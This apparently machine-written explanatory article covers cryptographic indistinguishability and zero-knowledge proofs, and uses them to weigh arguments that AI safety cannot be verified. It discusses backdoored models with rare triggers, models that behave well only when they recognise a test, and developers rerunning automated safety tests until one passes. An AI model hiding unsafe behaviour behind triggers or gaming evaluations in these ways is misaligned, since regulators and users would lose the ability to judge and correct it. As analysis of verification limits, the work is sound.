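# Computational and information-theoretic indistinguishability in arguments that AI safety cannot be verified

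## Perfect, statistical and computational indistinguishability

In cryptography, two things are indistinguishable when an observer who receives one of them cannot tell which it is. Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, traces the idea to two 1982 papers, one by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali and one by Andrew Yao. An early use was to define precisely what it means for an encrypted message to hide its content. Nobody who sees only the encrypted message should be able to tell which of two messages was encrypted.

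Many arguments that AI safety cannot be verified rely on the same idea. They claim that a safe system and an unsafe system look the same to whoever must judge them, so any verdict must be wrong about one of them. "Look the same" can mean that no observer could tell the two systems apart, however long it computed. Faster computers and better algorithms would then not help, and the only remedy would be to let the observer see more. It can also mean only that no observer with feasible computing power could tell them apart. In that case the argument also depends on an unproven mathematical conjecture, and a good enough algorithm would overturn it.

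### The distinguishing game

Cryptographers define indistinguishability precisely with a game. A referee holds two systems, one safe and one unsafe, picks one by tossing a fair coin, and gives the verifier a view of it. The verifier must then say which system was picked. The *verifier* is whoever must judge whether the system is safe, such as a regulator, a customer, a company's own testers, or another AI system. The *view* is everything the verifier gets to see. It may be a list of answers to questions, the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), the training data, or the trainer's random choices.

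A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, the verifier may pick its questions at random, and training usually starts from random numbers. Each system therefore produces a probability distribution over views. This distribution is P for the safe system and Q for the unsafe one. If the verifier is judging a training process rather than a finished model, P and Q also average over all the models the process could have produced.

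A test is any rule that takes a view and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Its *advantage* is how much more often it outputs "unsafe" on the unsafe system than on the safe one:

advantage = Pr[output "unsafe" on a view from Q] − Pr[output "unsafe" on a view from P].

The advantage is 0 for a test that ignores the view and 1 for a test that never errs. If a test has negative advantage, swapping its two outputs makes the advantage positive, so textbook definitions take the absolute value.

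Suppose the view is a chatbot's reply to a single dangerous request. The safe chatbot complies 10 percent of the time and otherwise refuses, while the unsafe one complies 30 percent of the time. A test that outputs "unsafe" when the chatbot complies, and "safe" when it refuses, has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and no other test based on that single reply has a larger advantage.

To see why, and to get the general rule, note that a test amounts to a set of views, namely those on which it outputs "unsafe". Each view v in the set adds Q(v) − P(v) to the advantage. The largest total comes from putting in every view that is likelier under Q than under P, and leaving out all the others. Tossing coins does not help, since a test that tosses coins is just a mixture of such sets and cannot beat the best set in the mixture. And because P and Q each add up to one, the surplus of Q over P on the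 chosen views equals the surplus of P over Q on the rest. The largest possible advantage is therefore

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|, with the sum running over all views.

This is the *total variation distance* (TV). Srivastava (2026) uses the same definition in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* and shows that when the referee's coin is fair, the best test picks the wrong system with probability (1 − TV)/2. For the chatbots that is 40 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

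The argument shows that a best test exists, but it puts no limit on how much computation the test needs. Applying the rule "compare P(v) with Q(v)" may take an astronomical amount, and this possibility accounts for every difference between the computational notion and the other two.

### The three notions

"Efficient" and "negligible" have no clear meaning for a single pair of distributions, so the definitions use a sequence of pairs, one for each value of a size parameter n, such as the length of a secret key or the dimension of a learning problem. An algorithm, which may be randomized, is *efficient* if its running time is bounded by some polynomial in n. A quantity is *negligible* if, for every positive polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) for all sufficiently large n. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n³ is not.

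Two sequences of views are *perfectly* indistinguishable if their total variation distance is zero for every n. They are *statistically* indistinguishable if the distance is negligible, so even a verifier with unlimited computation has only negligible advantage. Many authors call both notions information-theoretic. The sequences are *computationally* indistinguishable if every efficient test has negligible advantage, whatever the distance between them. Perfect indistinguishability implies statistical indistinguishability because zero is negligible, and statistical implies computational because efficient tests are a subset of all tests. Whether the reverse implications hold is a much harder question.

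The advantage must be negligible, not just small, because a verifier can repeat its test. A verifier with an advantage of 1/n³ per attempt can often reach a reliable verdict by combining a polynomial number of independent attempts, whereas a negligible advantage stays negligible when multiplied by any polynomial.

A statement about all sufficiently large n does not by itself establish anything about a real network of a particular size. That requires a concrete bound, such as "a distinguisher that runs for at most t steps has advantage at most ε", and not every theoretical paper gives one.

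### A generator and a one-time pad

A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from fair coin tosses. If a generator turns a 128-bit seed into 256 bits, the view from one source in the game is 256 fair coin tosses, and the view from the other is an output of the generator.

There are 2^128 seeds, so the generator has at most 2^128 different outputs, out of 2^256 strings of that length. Suppose a test outputs "generator" exactly when the string is one of these outputs. It is always right on a generated string, and it is wrong on a truly random string with probability at most 2^128 / 2^256 = 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39. Its advantage is therefore at least 1 − 2^−128, and so is the total variation distance between the two sources, which can be at most 1.

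The simplest way to run that test is to try all the seeds. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 of them, and a machine that tried a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years. A verifier that stops after 2^60 seeds detects the generator only if the right seed is among them, which gives an advantage of about 2^−68. A cleverer test might exploit some regularity in the generator's design, and weak generators do fail this way. Cryptographers believe that no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage against a good generator, but they have not proved this for any generator.

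The one-time pad achieves perfect indistinguishability. The sender adds a random 256-bit key to a 256-bit message, bit by bit without carrying, and uses the key only once. For any message and any encrypted string, exactly one key encrypts that message to that string, so every encrypted string has probability 2^−256 whichever message was sent. The encrypted strings for any two messages therefore have the same distribution, and the distance between the distributions is exactly zero. A verifier with unlimited time could try every key, but it would recover every possible 256-bit message and have no grounds for preferring one of them.

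If we replace the random key with the 256-bit output of the generator, an efficient observer sees no difference, provided the generator is good. But an observer with unlimited computing power can try all 2^128 seeds and rule out nearly every message. Given two candidate messages, it can usually tell which was sent. Shortening the key from 256 bits to 128 has therefore turned a perfect guarantee into a computational one, although no one examining the encrypted strings in practice would see a difference.

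### Why every computational limit is conditional

The generator, if it exists, supplies two distributions that are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no efficient test can separate them. Goldreich proved in 1990 that such pairs of efficiently samplable distributions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators exist, so no other such pair avoids this assumption.

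One direction follows from the example just given. The other is more surprising because it extracts a generator from any such pair. Let X and Y be the two distributions.

1. Replace each by a long list of independent samples from it. This pushes the statistical distance extremely close to 1, and efficient tests still fail.
2. Toss a coin. On heads write down the label 0 and a list from X, and on tails the label 1 and a list from Y. An unlimited observer could work out the label from the list almost without fail, so the label adds almost no randomness of its own.
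3. Compare this with the same lists under labels chosen by a fresh and unrelated coin toss. Here the label adds a full bit of randomness. Yet no efficient test can tell the correct labels from the random ones, because such a test would in effect separate X from Y.
4. The correctly labelled distribution thus appears to contain more randomness than it does. Goldreich takes the name for this, "false entropy", from Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby, along with their method for turning it into a generator by means of random hash functions.

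The same authors and Johan Håstad had shown that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if *one-way functions* do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert on typical outputs. The textbook candidate is multiplication of two large primes, which is one-way exactly when recovering the primes is hard. The Goldreich–Levin theorem offers the easiest way to follow the step from such a function to a generator. *Lecture 4* (Srinivasan and Shah, 2023) states the theorem for one-way functions that never send two inputs to the same output. From any of these, one can build another with a "hard-core" bit, a yes-or-no fact about the input that no efficient algorithm can predict from the output noticeably better than guessing. If the function also maps n-bit strings onto n-bit strings, then its output followed by the hard-core bit is one bit longer than the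 input and looks random. Repeating the step stretches the string further.

Suppose someone claims that no efficient verifier can tell certain safe AI systems from certain unsafe ones, although an unlimited verifier could. The systems come from training processes that somebody can run, so the views are efficiently samplable, and Goldreich's theorem applies. A proof of the claim without any assumption would therefore prove that one-way functions exist. It would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proposed seed is easy to check, so if P equalled NP, an efficient test could find out whether some seed produces a given string, and every generator would fail. So each computational limit rests on a *hardness assumption*, an unproven claim that some problem has no efficient solution. The theorem also implies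 that if generators do not exist, then for any two such training processes with clearly different views, some efficient test has a non-negligible advantage, at least for infinitely many sizes.

Distributions that nobody can efficiently produce are an exception. Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk showed by a counting argument, without any assumptions, that some pairs of such distributions are statistically far apart but still computationally indistinguishable. It is hard to see how this result could support a claim about models that companies train.

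The status of these assumptions was changing quickly at the end of 2026. On 24 November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he was 96 percent confident that P differs from NP. His confidence had fallen from 97 to 95 percent when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long hard search problems must take to solve. It rose again when both companies released proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP conjecture. Aaronson thought a proof for P and NP themselves might follow soon, but gave no date.

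Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not make the computational limits unconditional. P ≠ NP means that some problem is hard in its worst cases. A one-way function has to be hard on typical cases, and on cases that someone can generate together with their solutions, and no one has shown that the first kind of hardness implies the second. Proving directly that a generator is secure is also far out of reach. It requires ruling out every test of polynomial size, but for decades the known lower bounds for general Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) on comparably explicit problems were only linear in the size of the input. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI claimed a slightly more than linear bound for checking a list for duplicates in a preprint of November 2026. Referees have not yet reviewed the preprint.

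Assumptions about particular problems can also turn out to be false. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement of 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement exempts the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. This is a reason to check which assumption each computational limit uses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes generic assumptions, such as that one-way functions exist, from assumptions about one specific problem, such as finding the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). A limit that needs only some one-way function still holds if one candidate is broken, since another can take its place.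 If a limit rests on one specific problem, an efficient algorithm for that problem leaves the limit unproven, though the two systems might still be hard to tell apart for some other reason.

### The impossibility argument, premise by premise

With these definitions the general argument that safety cannot be verified takes a few lines.

Premise 1 is that the systems the verifier may have to judge include a safe one and an unsafe one (or two training processes, one yielding safe systems and the other unsafe ones).

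Premise 2: The verdict depends only on the view, and on any coins that the verifier tosses.

Premise 3: No test that the verifier can carry out has an advantage greater than ε on the two views.

For every test the verifier can carry out, the false-alarm rate plus the miss rate is at least 1 − ε.

A false alarm is the output "unsafe" on the safe system, and a miss is the output "safe" on the unsafe one. The miss rate is 1 minus the probability of the output "unsafe" on the unsafe system. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate therefore sum to 1 minus the advantage, and the advantage is at most ε by the third premise.

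With an advantage of 0.01, the verifier's two error rates sum to at least 0.99, however the errors are divided between them. If it misses only 1 percent of unsafe systems, it flags at least 98 percent of safe ones. If it clears every system, it raises no false alarms but misses every unsafe system.

Letting the verifier answer "inconclusive" does not help either. The probability that it clears the safe system can exceed the probability that it clears the unsafe one by at most ε. If ε is 0.01 and the verifier clears the unsafe system at most 1 percent of the time, it clears the safe one at most 2 percent of the time. It will call the safe system unsafe or answer "inconclusive" at least 98 percent of the time.

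The conclusion is narrower than it may sound, however. The inequality concerns two error rates and leaves open how many systems are unsafe. Suppose that one system in ten is unsafe, and that a test clears 50 percent of safe systems and 49 percent of unsafe ones. A clearance then lowers the probability that the system is unsafe only from 10 percent to about 9.8 percent, which is of little practical use. But an advantage of 0.01 also allows a test that clears one safe system in a hundred and never clears an unsafe one, so that its rare clearances would be conclusive. Such tests are ruled out for practical purposes only when ε is negligible.

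The first premise requires only one pair of systems. Such a pair shows that no test is right about every system, but not that tests fail on the systems developers actually build. How much the argument should worry a regulator depends on whether something like the unsafe system in the pair is likely to arise, by accident or by design. Impossibility proofs usually present the pair but don't address how likely the unsafe one is to arise.

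Most of the mathematical work goes into establishing the third premise. One way to do this is by simulation, in which a procedure without access to a secret produces the same view as one that has it. The premise's meaning also depends on which tests the phrase "that the verifier can carry out" covers. If it covers all tests, ε is the total variation distance and the limit is statistical. If it covers only efficient tests, ε is negligible, but only under a hardness assumption.

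### What the verifier sees, how often it may ask, and how long it computes

A limit on verification may arise because the verifier sees too little, has too few samples or queries, or can do too little computation.

A verifier with *black-box* access to a model sees only the model's answers to inputs the verifier chooses, while one with *white-box* access has the model's full description, including the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that in their paper the two terms refer to the power of the party looking for a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret key sets off), not the power of the attacker. White-box access is at least as good as black-box access, since anyone who has the weights can run the model. But it may not reveal, for example, the random choices made during training or the inputs the system will meet in use.

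More samples make the two chatbots easier to tell apart. They comply with 10 and 30 percent of dangerous requests, so one reply gives an advantage of at most 0.2. With ten independent replies, the best test outputs "unsafe" when the chatbot complies at least twice. Its false-alarm rate is about 26 percent and its miss rate about 15 percent, which gives an advantage of 0.59. With a hundred replies, both error rates can be below 1 percent. Srivastava proves an upper bound on this growth: if one sample has distance τ, then m independent samples have distance at most 1 − (1 − τ)^m. For τ = 0.01 and a hundred samples, the bound is about 0.63, so the false-alarm and miss rates still sum to at least 0.37.

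Efficient tests gain far less from repetition when the two distributions are computationally indistinguishable and efficiently samplable. Suppose that an efficient test separates m samples of X from m samples of Y with advantage a. If the samples are changed from X to Y one at a time, the test's acceptance probability shifts by at least a/m per step on average, so some single change shifts it by at least that much. A verifier can then separate X from Y with one real sample by generating the other m − 1 itself. So if one sample gives only negligible advantage, any polynomial number of samples does too. This conclusion can fail without efficient sampling. Goldreich and Sudan (1998) show in *Computational Indistinguishability* that some pairs of distributions that can't be efficiently sampled are easy to separate with k + 1 samples but impossible to separate efficiently with k.

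With queries, unlike samples, the verifier chooses the inputs and can base each choice on earlier answers. *How to Construct Random Functions*, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, uses any one-way function to build a family of functions, each fixed by a secret k-bit key and giving k-bit answers. No efficient test can tell such a function from a completely random one, even if the test chooses the inputs. The obstacle is computation rather than the number of queries, because a verifier with unlimited computing power needs only two. The two answers together have 2k bits, and the 2^k keys can produce at most 2^k of the 2^(2k) possible pairs, so the statistical distance between the keyed and random cases is at least 1 − 2^−k.

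A verifier can also be limited in queries rather than computation. A *query-bounded verifier* can compute without limit but can put only a limited number of inputs to the system. If the unsafe model differs from the safe one on a single input, picked at random among N, a black-box verifier that makes q queries has at most a q/N chance of trying that input, and no amount of computation on the answers can raise that chance. Limits on such a verifier need no hardness assumption, and no algorithm can break them, but they may disappear as soon as the verifier gets more queries or access to the weights.

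Even perfect indistinguishability holds only for a given view. Under the one-time pad, the distance between the encryptions of two messages is zero for an observer who sees one encrypted string. If the sender reuses the key for a second message, the two encrypted strings are equal exactly when the messages are. An observer can then tell whether the sender repeated a message by comparing the strings, so the observer's advantage rises from 0 to 1 without any progress in algorithms.

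## Zero-knowledge proofs and the simulation of what a verifier sees

With the one-time pad we could compare the two distributions directly, but this is rarely possible when the view is a long exchange of messages, each depending on the ones before it. Cryptographers instead argue by *simulation*. They write a program, the *simulator*, that does not have the secret, and show that its output has the same distribution as the verifier's view. The verifier therefore learns nothing about the secret from its view, because it could have run the simulator instead.

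Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, used this argument to define what a proof reveals beyond the truth of its conclusion. Showing a round trip through every town in a road network proves that one exists, but it also reveals the route to the verifier. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

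A zero-knowledge proof is a conversation between a prover and a verifier, both of whom may toss coins. If the statement is true and both follow the rules, the verifier accepts with overwhelming probability. If it is false, the verifier rejects with overwhelming probability whatever the prover does, a property called *soundness*. The verifier needs only efficient computation, and it has to trust its own coin tosses but not the prover.

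### A proof that two graphs are isomorphic

A graph is a set of numbered points with lines joining some pairs of them. Two graphs G₀ and G₁ are *isomorphic* if some renumbering of the points of G₀ turns it into G₁. Suppose the prover knows such a renumbering, π, and wants to convince the verifier that one exists without revealing it. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives a protocol for this in which each round has four steps.

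1. The prover picks a random renumbering σ, applies it to G₁ and sends the resulting graph H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin b and asks for a renumbering that turns G_b into H.
3. The prover answers with σ if b is 1, and with "π, then σ" if b is 0.
4. The verifier applies the answer to G_b and rejects unless the result is H.

A prover that knows π passes every round. If the graphs are not isomorphic, H can be isomorphic to at most one of them, and the prover has to send H before it learns which graph the verifier will ask about. The prover therefore passes a round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds with probability at most 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million.

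The prover needs a new H in every round. If it answered both questions about the same H, the verifier could combine the two answers into π.

### The simulator, and why its output is identical

If a verifier follows the rules, its view of one round consists of H, the coin b and the answer τ. If b is 1, then τ is σ, which is equally likely to be any of the n! renumberings of n points. If b is 0, then τ is π followed by σ, which is also equally likely to be any of them, because putting the fixed renumbering π before every possible σ only reorders the list of renumberings. So each pair (b, τ) has probability 1/(2·n!), and the pair determines H. For graphs with four points, there are 24 renumberings and 48 pairs, each with probability 1/48.

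The simulator works in the opposite order. It picks b and τ at random, computes H by applying τ to G_b, and then writes down H, b and τ as if H had come first. Each pair (b, τ) again has probability 1/(2·n!), so the total variation distance between the real and simulated views is exactly zero, even though the simulator does not know π.

A dishonest verifier might compute its question from H instead of tossing a coin, to try to extract something useful. Goldreich and colleagues therefore let the simulator use the verifier's program, with its coins fixed in advance. The simulator guesses which graph the program will choose, builds H from that graph and runs the program on it. If the guess was right, the simulator records the round. Otherwise it discards the attempt, returns the program to its state at the start of the round and tries again.

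Because the graphs are isomorphic, a random renumbering of G₀ has the same distribution as a random renumbering of G₁. H therefore carries no information about the guess, which is right exactly half the time whatever rule the program follows. A round takes two attempts on average, so 20 rounds take an average of 40. Discarding failed attempts does not distort the result, because every H has the same 1/2 chance of being kept. Given H and the question, τ is equally likely to be any renumbering that turns the chosen graph into H, just as in a real round, so the two distributions are again identical.

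The argument depends on playing the rounds one after another. If the prover sent all 20 graphs at once, the simulator would have to guess all 20 questions correctly in the same attempt. That would take about a million attempts, and each further round would double the number. Goldreich and colleagues could not prove that this parallel version is zero-knowledge. They cite a result that no simulator using the verifier's program in this way can simulate the parallel version unless graph isomorphism has an efficient algorithm.

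### Three grades of zero-knowledge, and what belongs in the view

Zero-knowledge is *perfect*, *statistical* or *computational* according to whether the simulated and real views are perfectly, statistically or computationally indistinguishable. In each case the condition applies only when the statement is true, and it must hold for every efficient verifier, including those that deviate from the protocol. A small change to the simulator can move a protocol from perfect to statistical. The simulator for graph isomorphism is fast on average but occasionally needs many attempts. If it gives up on a round after 20 attempts, the probability that it fails somewhere in 20 rounds is at most 20/2²⁰, or about 0.00002. In general, with m rounds and at most m attempts at each, the statistical distance between the simulated and real views is at most m/2^m, which is negligible but no longer zero.

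A verifier with unlimited computing power could find a renumbering on its own by trying all n! possibilities. Perfect zero-knowledge means only that the conversation does not help the verifier find one.

The definition also depends on counting the verifier's random choices as part of the view. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which the verifier picks a random number x, squares it, and sends the remainder on division by a composite number N. The prover replies with a random square root y of that remainder. Someone who reads only the two messages learns nothing, because anyone can pick a y and square it, so the protocol would count as perfectly zero-knowledge if the view left out x. But the verifier also knows x, which can help it factor N. If N is 15 and x is 2, the remainder is 4, whose square roots are 2, 7, 8 and 13. On receiving 7, the verifier subtracts 2 and gets 5, a factor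 of 15. On receiving 8, it gets 6, which shares the factor 3 with 15. Even for large N, the verifier gets a factor at least half the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the verifier an extra input representing any information it already has, for instance from earlier conversations. The simulator gets the same input and must reproduce the verifier's view. Without this extra input, they could not prove that a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero-knowledge when the prover and verifier repeat it.

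### Three-colouring and locked boxes

Goldreich and colleagues also gave a protocol that covers not just graph isomorphism but every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In it, the prover shows that a graph has a *three-colouring*, which gives each point one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Three-colouring is *NP-complete*, which means that an efficient procedure can turn any statement with a short, checkable proof into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the statement is true. The same procedure turns the proof into a colouring, so a prover who has the proof needs no extraordinary computing power.

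In each round the prover shuffles the names of the three colours at random, writes the colour of each point on a slip of paper and locks each slip in its own box. The verifier picks a line at random, and the prover hands over the keys to the boxes at its two ends. The verifier rejects if the two colours are the same. If the graph has no three-colouring, at least one line must have the same colour at both ends, so with m lines the verifier catches the prover with probability at least 1/m per round. With 100 lines, a cheating prover's chance of escaping detection falls below one in a million after about 1,400 rounds. Goldreich and colleagues use m² rounds, which makes the chance at most e^−m.

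In each round, the verifier sees two different random colours, which it could have picked itself. The prover reshuffles the colour names every round, so the verifier cannot reconstruct the colouring from many rounds.

When the two parties only exchange messages, a *commitment* replaces the locked box. The sender first sends a string that fixes a message without showing it. Later, the sender reveals the message and the random coins used to make the string, so that the receiver can check the string. A commitment is *hiding* if the receiver cannot learn the message before the sender reveals it, and *binding* if the sender cannot reveal a different message. In the three-colouring protocol, the commitment is an encryption of the colour, and it is binding because no string is an encryption of two different colours.

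The simulator for this version picks a random line, commits to two different random colours at its ends, and commits to 0, which is not a colour, everywhere else. It keeps the round if the verifier's program selects the same line, which happens with probability close to 1/m. An efficient test that separated these views from real ones would also separate encryptions of different messages, contradicting the assumption that the encryption is secure. Any one-way function is enough to build suitable commitments.

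A verifier with unlimited computation can find the value in each commitment by trying 0 and every colour with every possible sequence of coins until it reproduces the string. In a real view it finds a colour at every point, while in a simulated view it finds zeros at all but two. Checking whether any commitment contains a 0 therefore distinguishes the views with advantage 1 on any graph with more than two points, although no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage.

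A verifier with unlimited computing power could also find a three-colouring without the prover, by trying every possible colouring. But a graph may have many three-colourings, and such a verifier can learn from the commitments which one the prover holds, up to the names of the colours. Two provers with different colourings can therefore look the same to every efficient verifier even though an unlimited one can fully distinguish them.

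### Why statistical zero-knowledge probably does not cover NP

In *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge*, Fortnow gave strong evidence that no protocol can hide the colouring from everyone. He examined what the simulator does when the statement is false, a case in which the definition of zero-knowledge requires nothing of it.

When the statement is false, the simulator might produce nonsense or conversations in which the verifier rejects, and either output reveals that the statement is false. It might instead produce conversations in which the verifier accepts. Soundness implies that a real prover could produce these only very rarely, so the simulated prover's messages must depend on coin flips by the verifier that a real prover could not see. A party with unlimited computation can demonstrate this dependence.

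The simulator from the zero-knowledge proof that two graphs are isomorphic can also be used in an interactive proof that they are not. The verifier runs the simulator, shows the resulting graph H to a prover with unlimited computing power, and asks whether H came from G₀ or G₁. The prover is always right if G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic, but can only guess if they are.

In general, Fortnow compares the set of all coin sequences that fit the verifier's messages so far with the set of those the simulator could have used to produce the conversation. The two sets are about the same size when the statement is true. If the statement is false but its simulation looks convincing, the first set is much larger at some point in the conversation, and a prover can demonstrate this in a few messages using random hash functions.

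If three-colouring had a statistical zero-knowledge proof, there would be short interactive proofs that a graph has *no* three-colouring. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos had shown that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of classes of apparently increasingly hard problems, starting with P and NP, and most complexity theorists expect all its levels to be different. Aiello and Håstad showed in *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Languages Can Be Recognized in Two Rounds* that any statement with a statistical zero-knowledge proof also has an interactive proof of two messages, however long the original conversation was.

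Neither method works for computational zero-knowledge because, as Aiello and Hastad point out, the simulated prover exploits the verifier's coin tosses even when the statement is true. In the three-colouring protocol, it commits to real colours only at the vertices it expects the verifier to check.

These results also depend on the conjecture that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which is unproven and stronger than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, every problem in NP would have a trivial perfect zero-knowledge proof, in which the prover sends nothing and the verifier works out the answer alone.

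### No commitment withstands two unlimited parties

The three-colouring protocol leaks to an unlimited verifier because its commitments hide only from efficient receivers. We could use commitments that hide from everyone instead, but these cannot bind an unlimited sender. The proof takes a few lines and is an exercise in *Problem Set 4* (Canetti and Haitner, 2011).

Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the receiver's view when an honest sender commits to 0 and to 1, and let ε be the total variation distance between them. A dishonest sender commits to 0 honestly, then searches for coins with which an honest sender committing to 1 would have sent the same messages. If it finds them, it reveals a 1, and the receiver has to accept because an honest sender could have done the same. The search fails only on views that have probability zero under P₁. These views have total probability at most ε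 under P₀, since checking for them would otherwise distinguish P₀ from P₁ with advantage greater than ε. The sender can therefore switch the committed bit from 0 to 1 with probability at least 1 − ε.

If an unlimited receiver has an advantage of at most 0.01, an unlimited sender can cheat successfully at least 99 percent of the time. With perfect hiding, the sender can always cheat successfully. Protecting against one party with unlimited computing power therefore requires the other party's computing power to be limited.

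The proof assumes that the parties only exchange messages, and *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment* states the same condition for the result. The result therefore does not apply to a physical box with a good lock. The lock prevents the receiver from looking inside and the sender from changing the slip, and neither protection depends on computation.

### Proofs and arguments

Using statistically hiding commitments in the three-colouring protocol protects the secret unconditionally but weakens soundness. A prover with unlimited computing power could open any commitment as any colour, and so convince the verifier that a graph without a three-colouring has one. Cryptographers call a protocol that is sound only against efficient provers an *argument*, and reserve the word *proof* for one that is sound against all provers. Fortnow's theorem assumes soundness against all provers, so it does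 not apply to arguments. Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Statistically hiding commitments and statistical zero-knowledge arguments from any one-way function*, showed that if one-way functions exist, every problem in NP has a statistical zero-knowledge argument.

The same hardness assumption can thus protect either the secret or the verifier, and the choice matters if someone later breaks the cryptography. A verifier that recorded a computational zero-knowledge proof could then extract the colouring from the recording. With a statistical zero-knowledge argument, the recording would remain useless, and the prover could no longer cheat in a finished session. An argument is riskier, however, when the prover may already have algorithms or computers that the verifier does not know about, which could well be the case if the prover is a leading AI developer.

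### From secrets to safety

Simulation can establish the third premise of the impossibility argument, that no test has more than a small advantage. If a single simulator, given no information about whether a system is safe, produces views within distance ε of both the safe system's views and the unsafe system's views, then the two systems' views are within 2ε of each other. If ε is zero, the view carries no evidence of safety. The same reasoning works for efficient tests, with advantage in place of distance.

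Given two graphs that are not isomorphic, the graph isomorphism simulator still writes out 20 rounds in which the verifier accepts. A recording of an accepted proof should therefore not persuade anyone who was absent. The verifier that took part has good reason to be persuaded, because it knows that it chose each question after seeing H. A log of safety tests that a developer hands to a regulator has the same weakness as the recording if the developer could have chosen the questions after seeing the answers.

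A simulator is a device used in a proof, and its existence does not mean that an unsafe system could pass for a safe one. The simulator succeeds by running the verifier's program, rewinding it and discarding failed attempts, none of which a prover can do with a live verifier. Graph isomorphism has a perfect simulator, but a prover with two non-isomorphic graphs gets through 20 live rounds at most about once in a million tries. Showing that safety cannot be verified requires describing an unsafe system that answers the verifier's questions as they come.

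Resetting the other party matters in practice because both parties may be software. A developer with its own copy of an automated safety test can rerun the test until its system passes and submit only that run. A verifier that can restore an AI system to a saved state has a similar advantage over the system. In the graph protocol, such a verifier could ask both questions about the same H and compute π from the answers.

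## Testing a model from outside when its unsafe inputs are rare

In the graph protocol, each question has an even chance of exposing a cheating prover, so 20 questions will almost certainly expose one. Tests of an AI model come with no such guarantee. If a model misbehaves on one input in a thousand, a verifier that runs a hundred random tests will probably see nothing wrong. Those inputs may be far more common once people start using the model. In a February 2026 preprint, Srivastava works out how badly a verifier can misjudge a model in this situation.

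### Two models that differ only on trigger inputs

In this setting, an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain *trigger* inputs. Triggers make up a share ε of the verifier's test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in deployment. The verifier sees only the model's answers.

Each answer has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible). L is the gap between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. The verifier wants to estimate the *deployment risk*, the average loss in real use, which is δL higher for the unsafe model. If L is 1 and half of all deployment inputs are triggers, the risk is 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the unsafe one.

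Tests can miss unsafe inputs even if nobody has hidden them. Srivastava gives the example of a language model whose test set contains hardly any toxic prompts, although some of its users write almost nothing else. Another example is a self-driving car that was tested in very little snow and whose buyer lives in a snowy region. A trigger for unsafe behaviour can also be deliberate, as with a backdoor or a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

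### Random tests

Suppose the verifier draws m test inputs at random and then estimates the deployment risk. Srivastava bounds its average error in four steps.

1. A single test lands on a trigger with probability ε. Otherwise the two models' answers have the same distribution, so the total variation distance between the views is at most ε.
2. By the bound on independent samples, the distance after m tests is at most 1 − (1−ε)^m.
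3. The two possible risks are δL apart. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between them is therefore off by at least δL/2.
4. If a fair coin decides which model the verifier gets, even the best test picks the wrong one with probability at least (1−ε)^m / 2.

Multiplying the last two quantities gives an average error of at least

(δL/4)(1−ε)^m,

and on at least one of the two models the verifier must do this badly. For ε = 0.001, m = 100, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, the factor (1−ε)^m is about 0.905 and the bound is about 0.113.

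A more direct argument doubles this figure. With probability (1−ε)^m the verifier meets no trigger, and then it has the same information about both models. Whatever estimate it gives, its errors on the two models add up to at least δL. The average errors therefore add up to at least δL(1−ε)^m, and the larger is at least half of that, or 0.226 in the example. A verifier that ran no tests could keep its error to 0.25 by always answering 0.25, so a hundred tests reduce this error by less than a tenth.

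The limit fades quickly as the number of tests grows. With ε, δ and L as before:

| Random tests | Chance of meeting no trigger | Srivastava's lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.113 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.046 |
| 2,996 | 5.0% | 0.006 |
| 4,606 | 1.0% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.000006 |

Finding the first trigger takes 1/ε tests on average, which is 1,000 here, and 2,996 tests give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A developer can easily run that many automated tests, but at ε = 10^−9 the same chance would require about three billion.

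These numbers assume that the verifier recognises every bad answer it sees. Srivastava assumes that the safe and unsafe models never give the same answer on a trigger. If the unsafe model writes code with a subtle flaw, a verifier that misses nine in ten such flaws needs ten times as many tests.

The verifier also doesn't know ε in advance. After about 3,000 tests without a bad answer, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence that ε is below 0.001. But this puts no limit on δ, the number that matters to users.

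### Tests that the verifier chooses

A verifier need not test at random. It can choose any input, and base each choice on the answers so far. For a verifier that makes at most m queries, Srivastava proves that the error can still be as large as

(εL/4)(1−mε).

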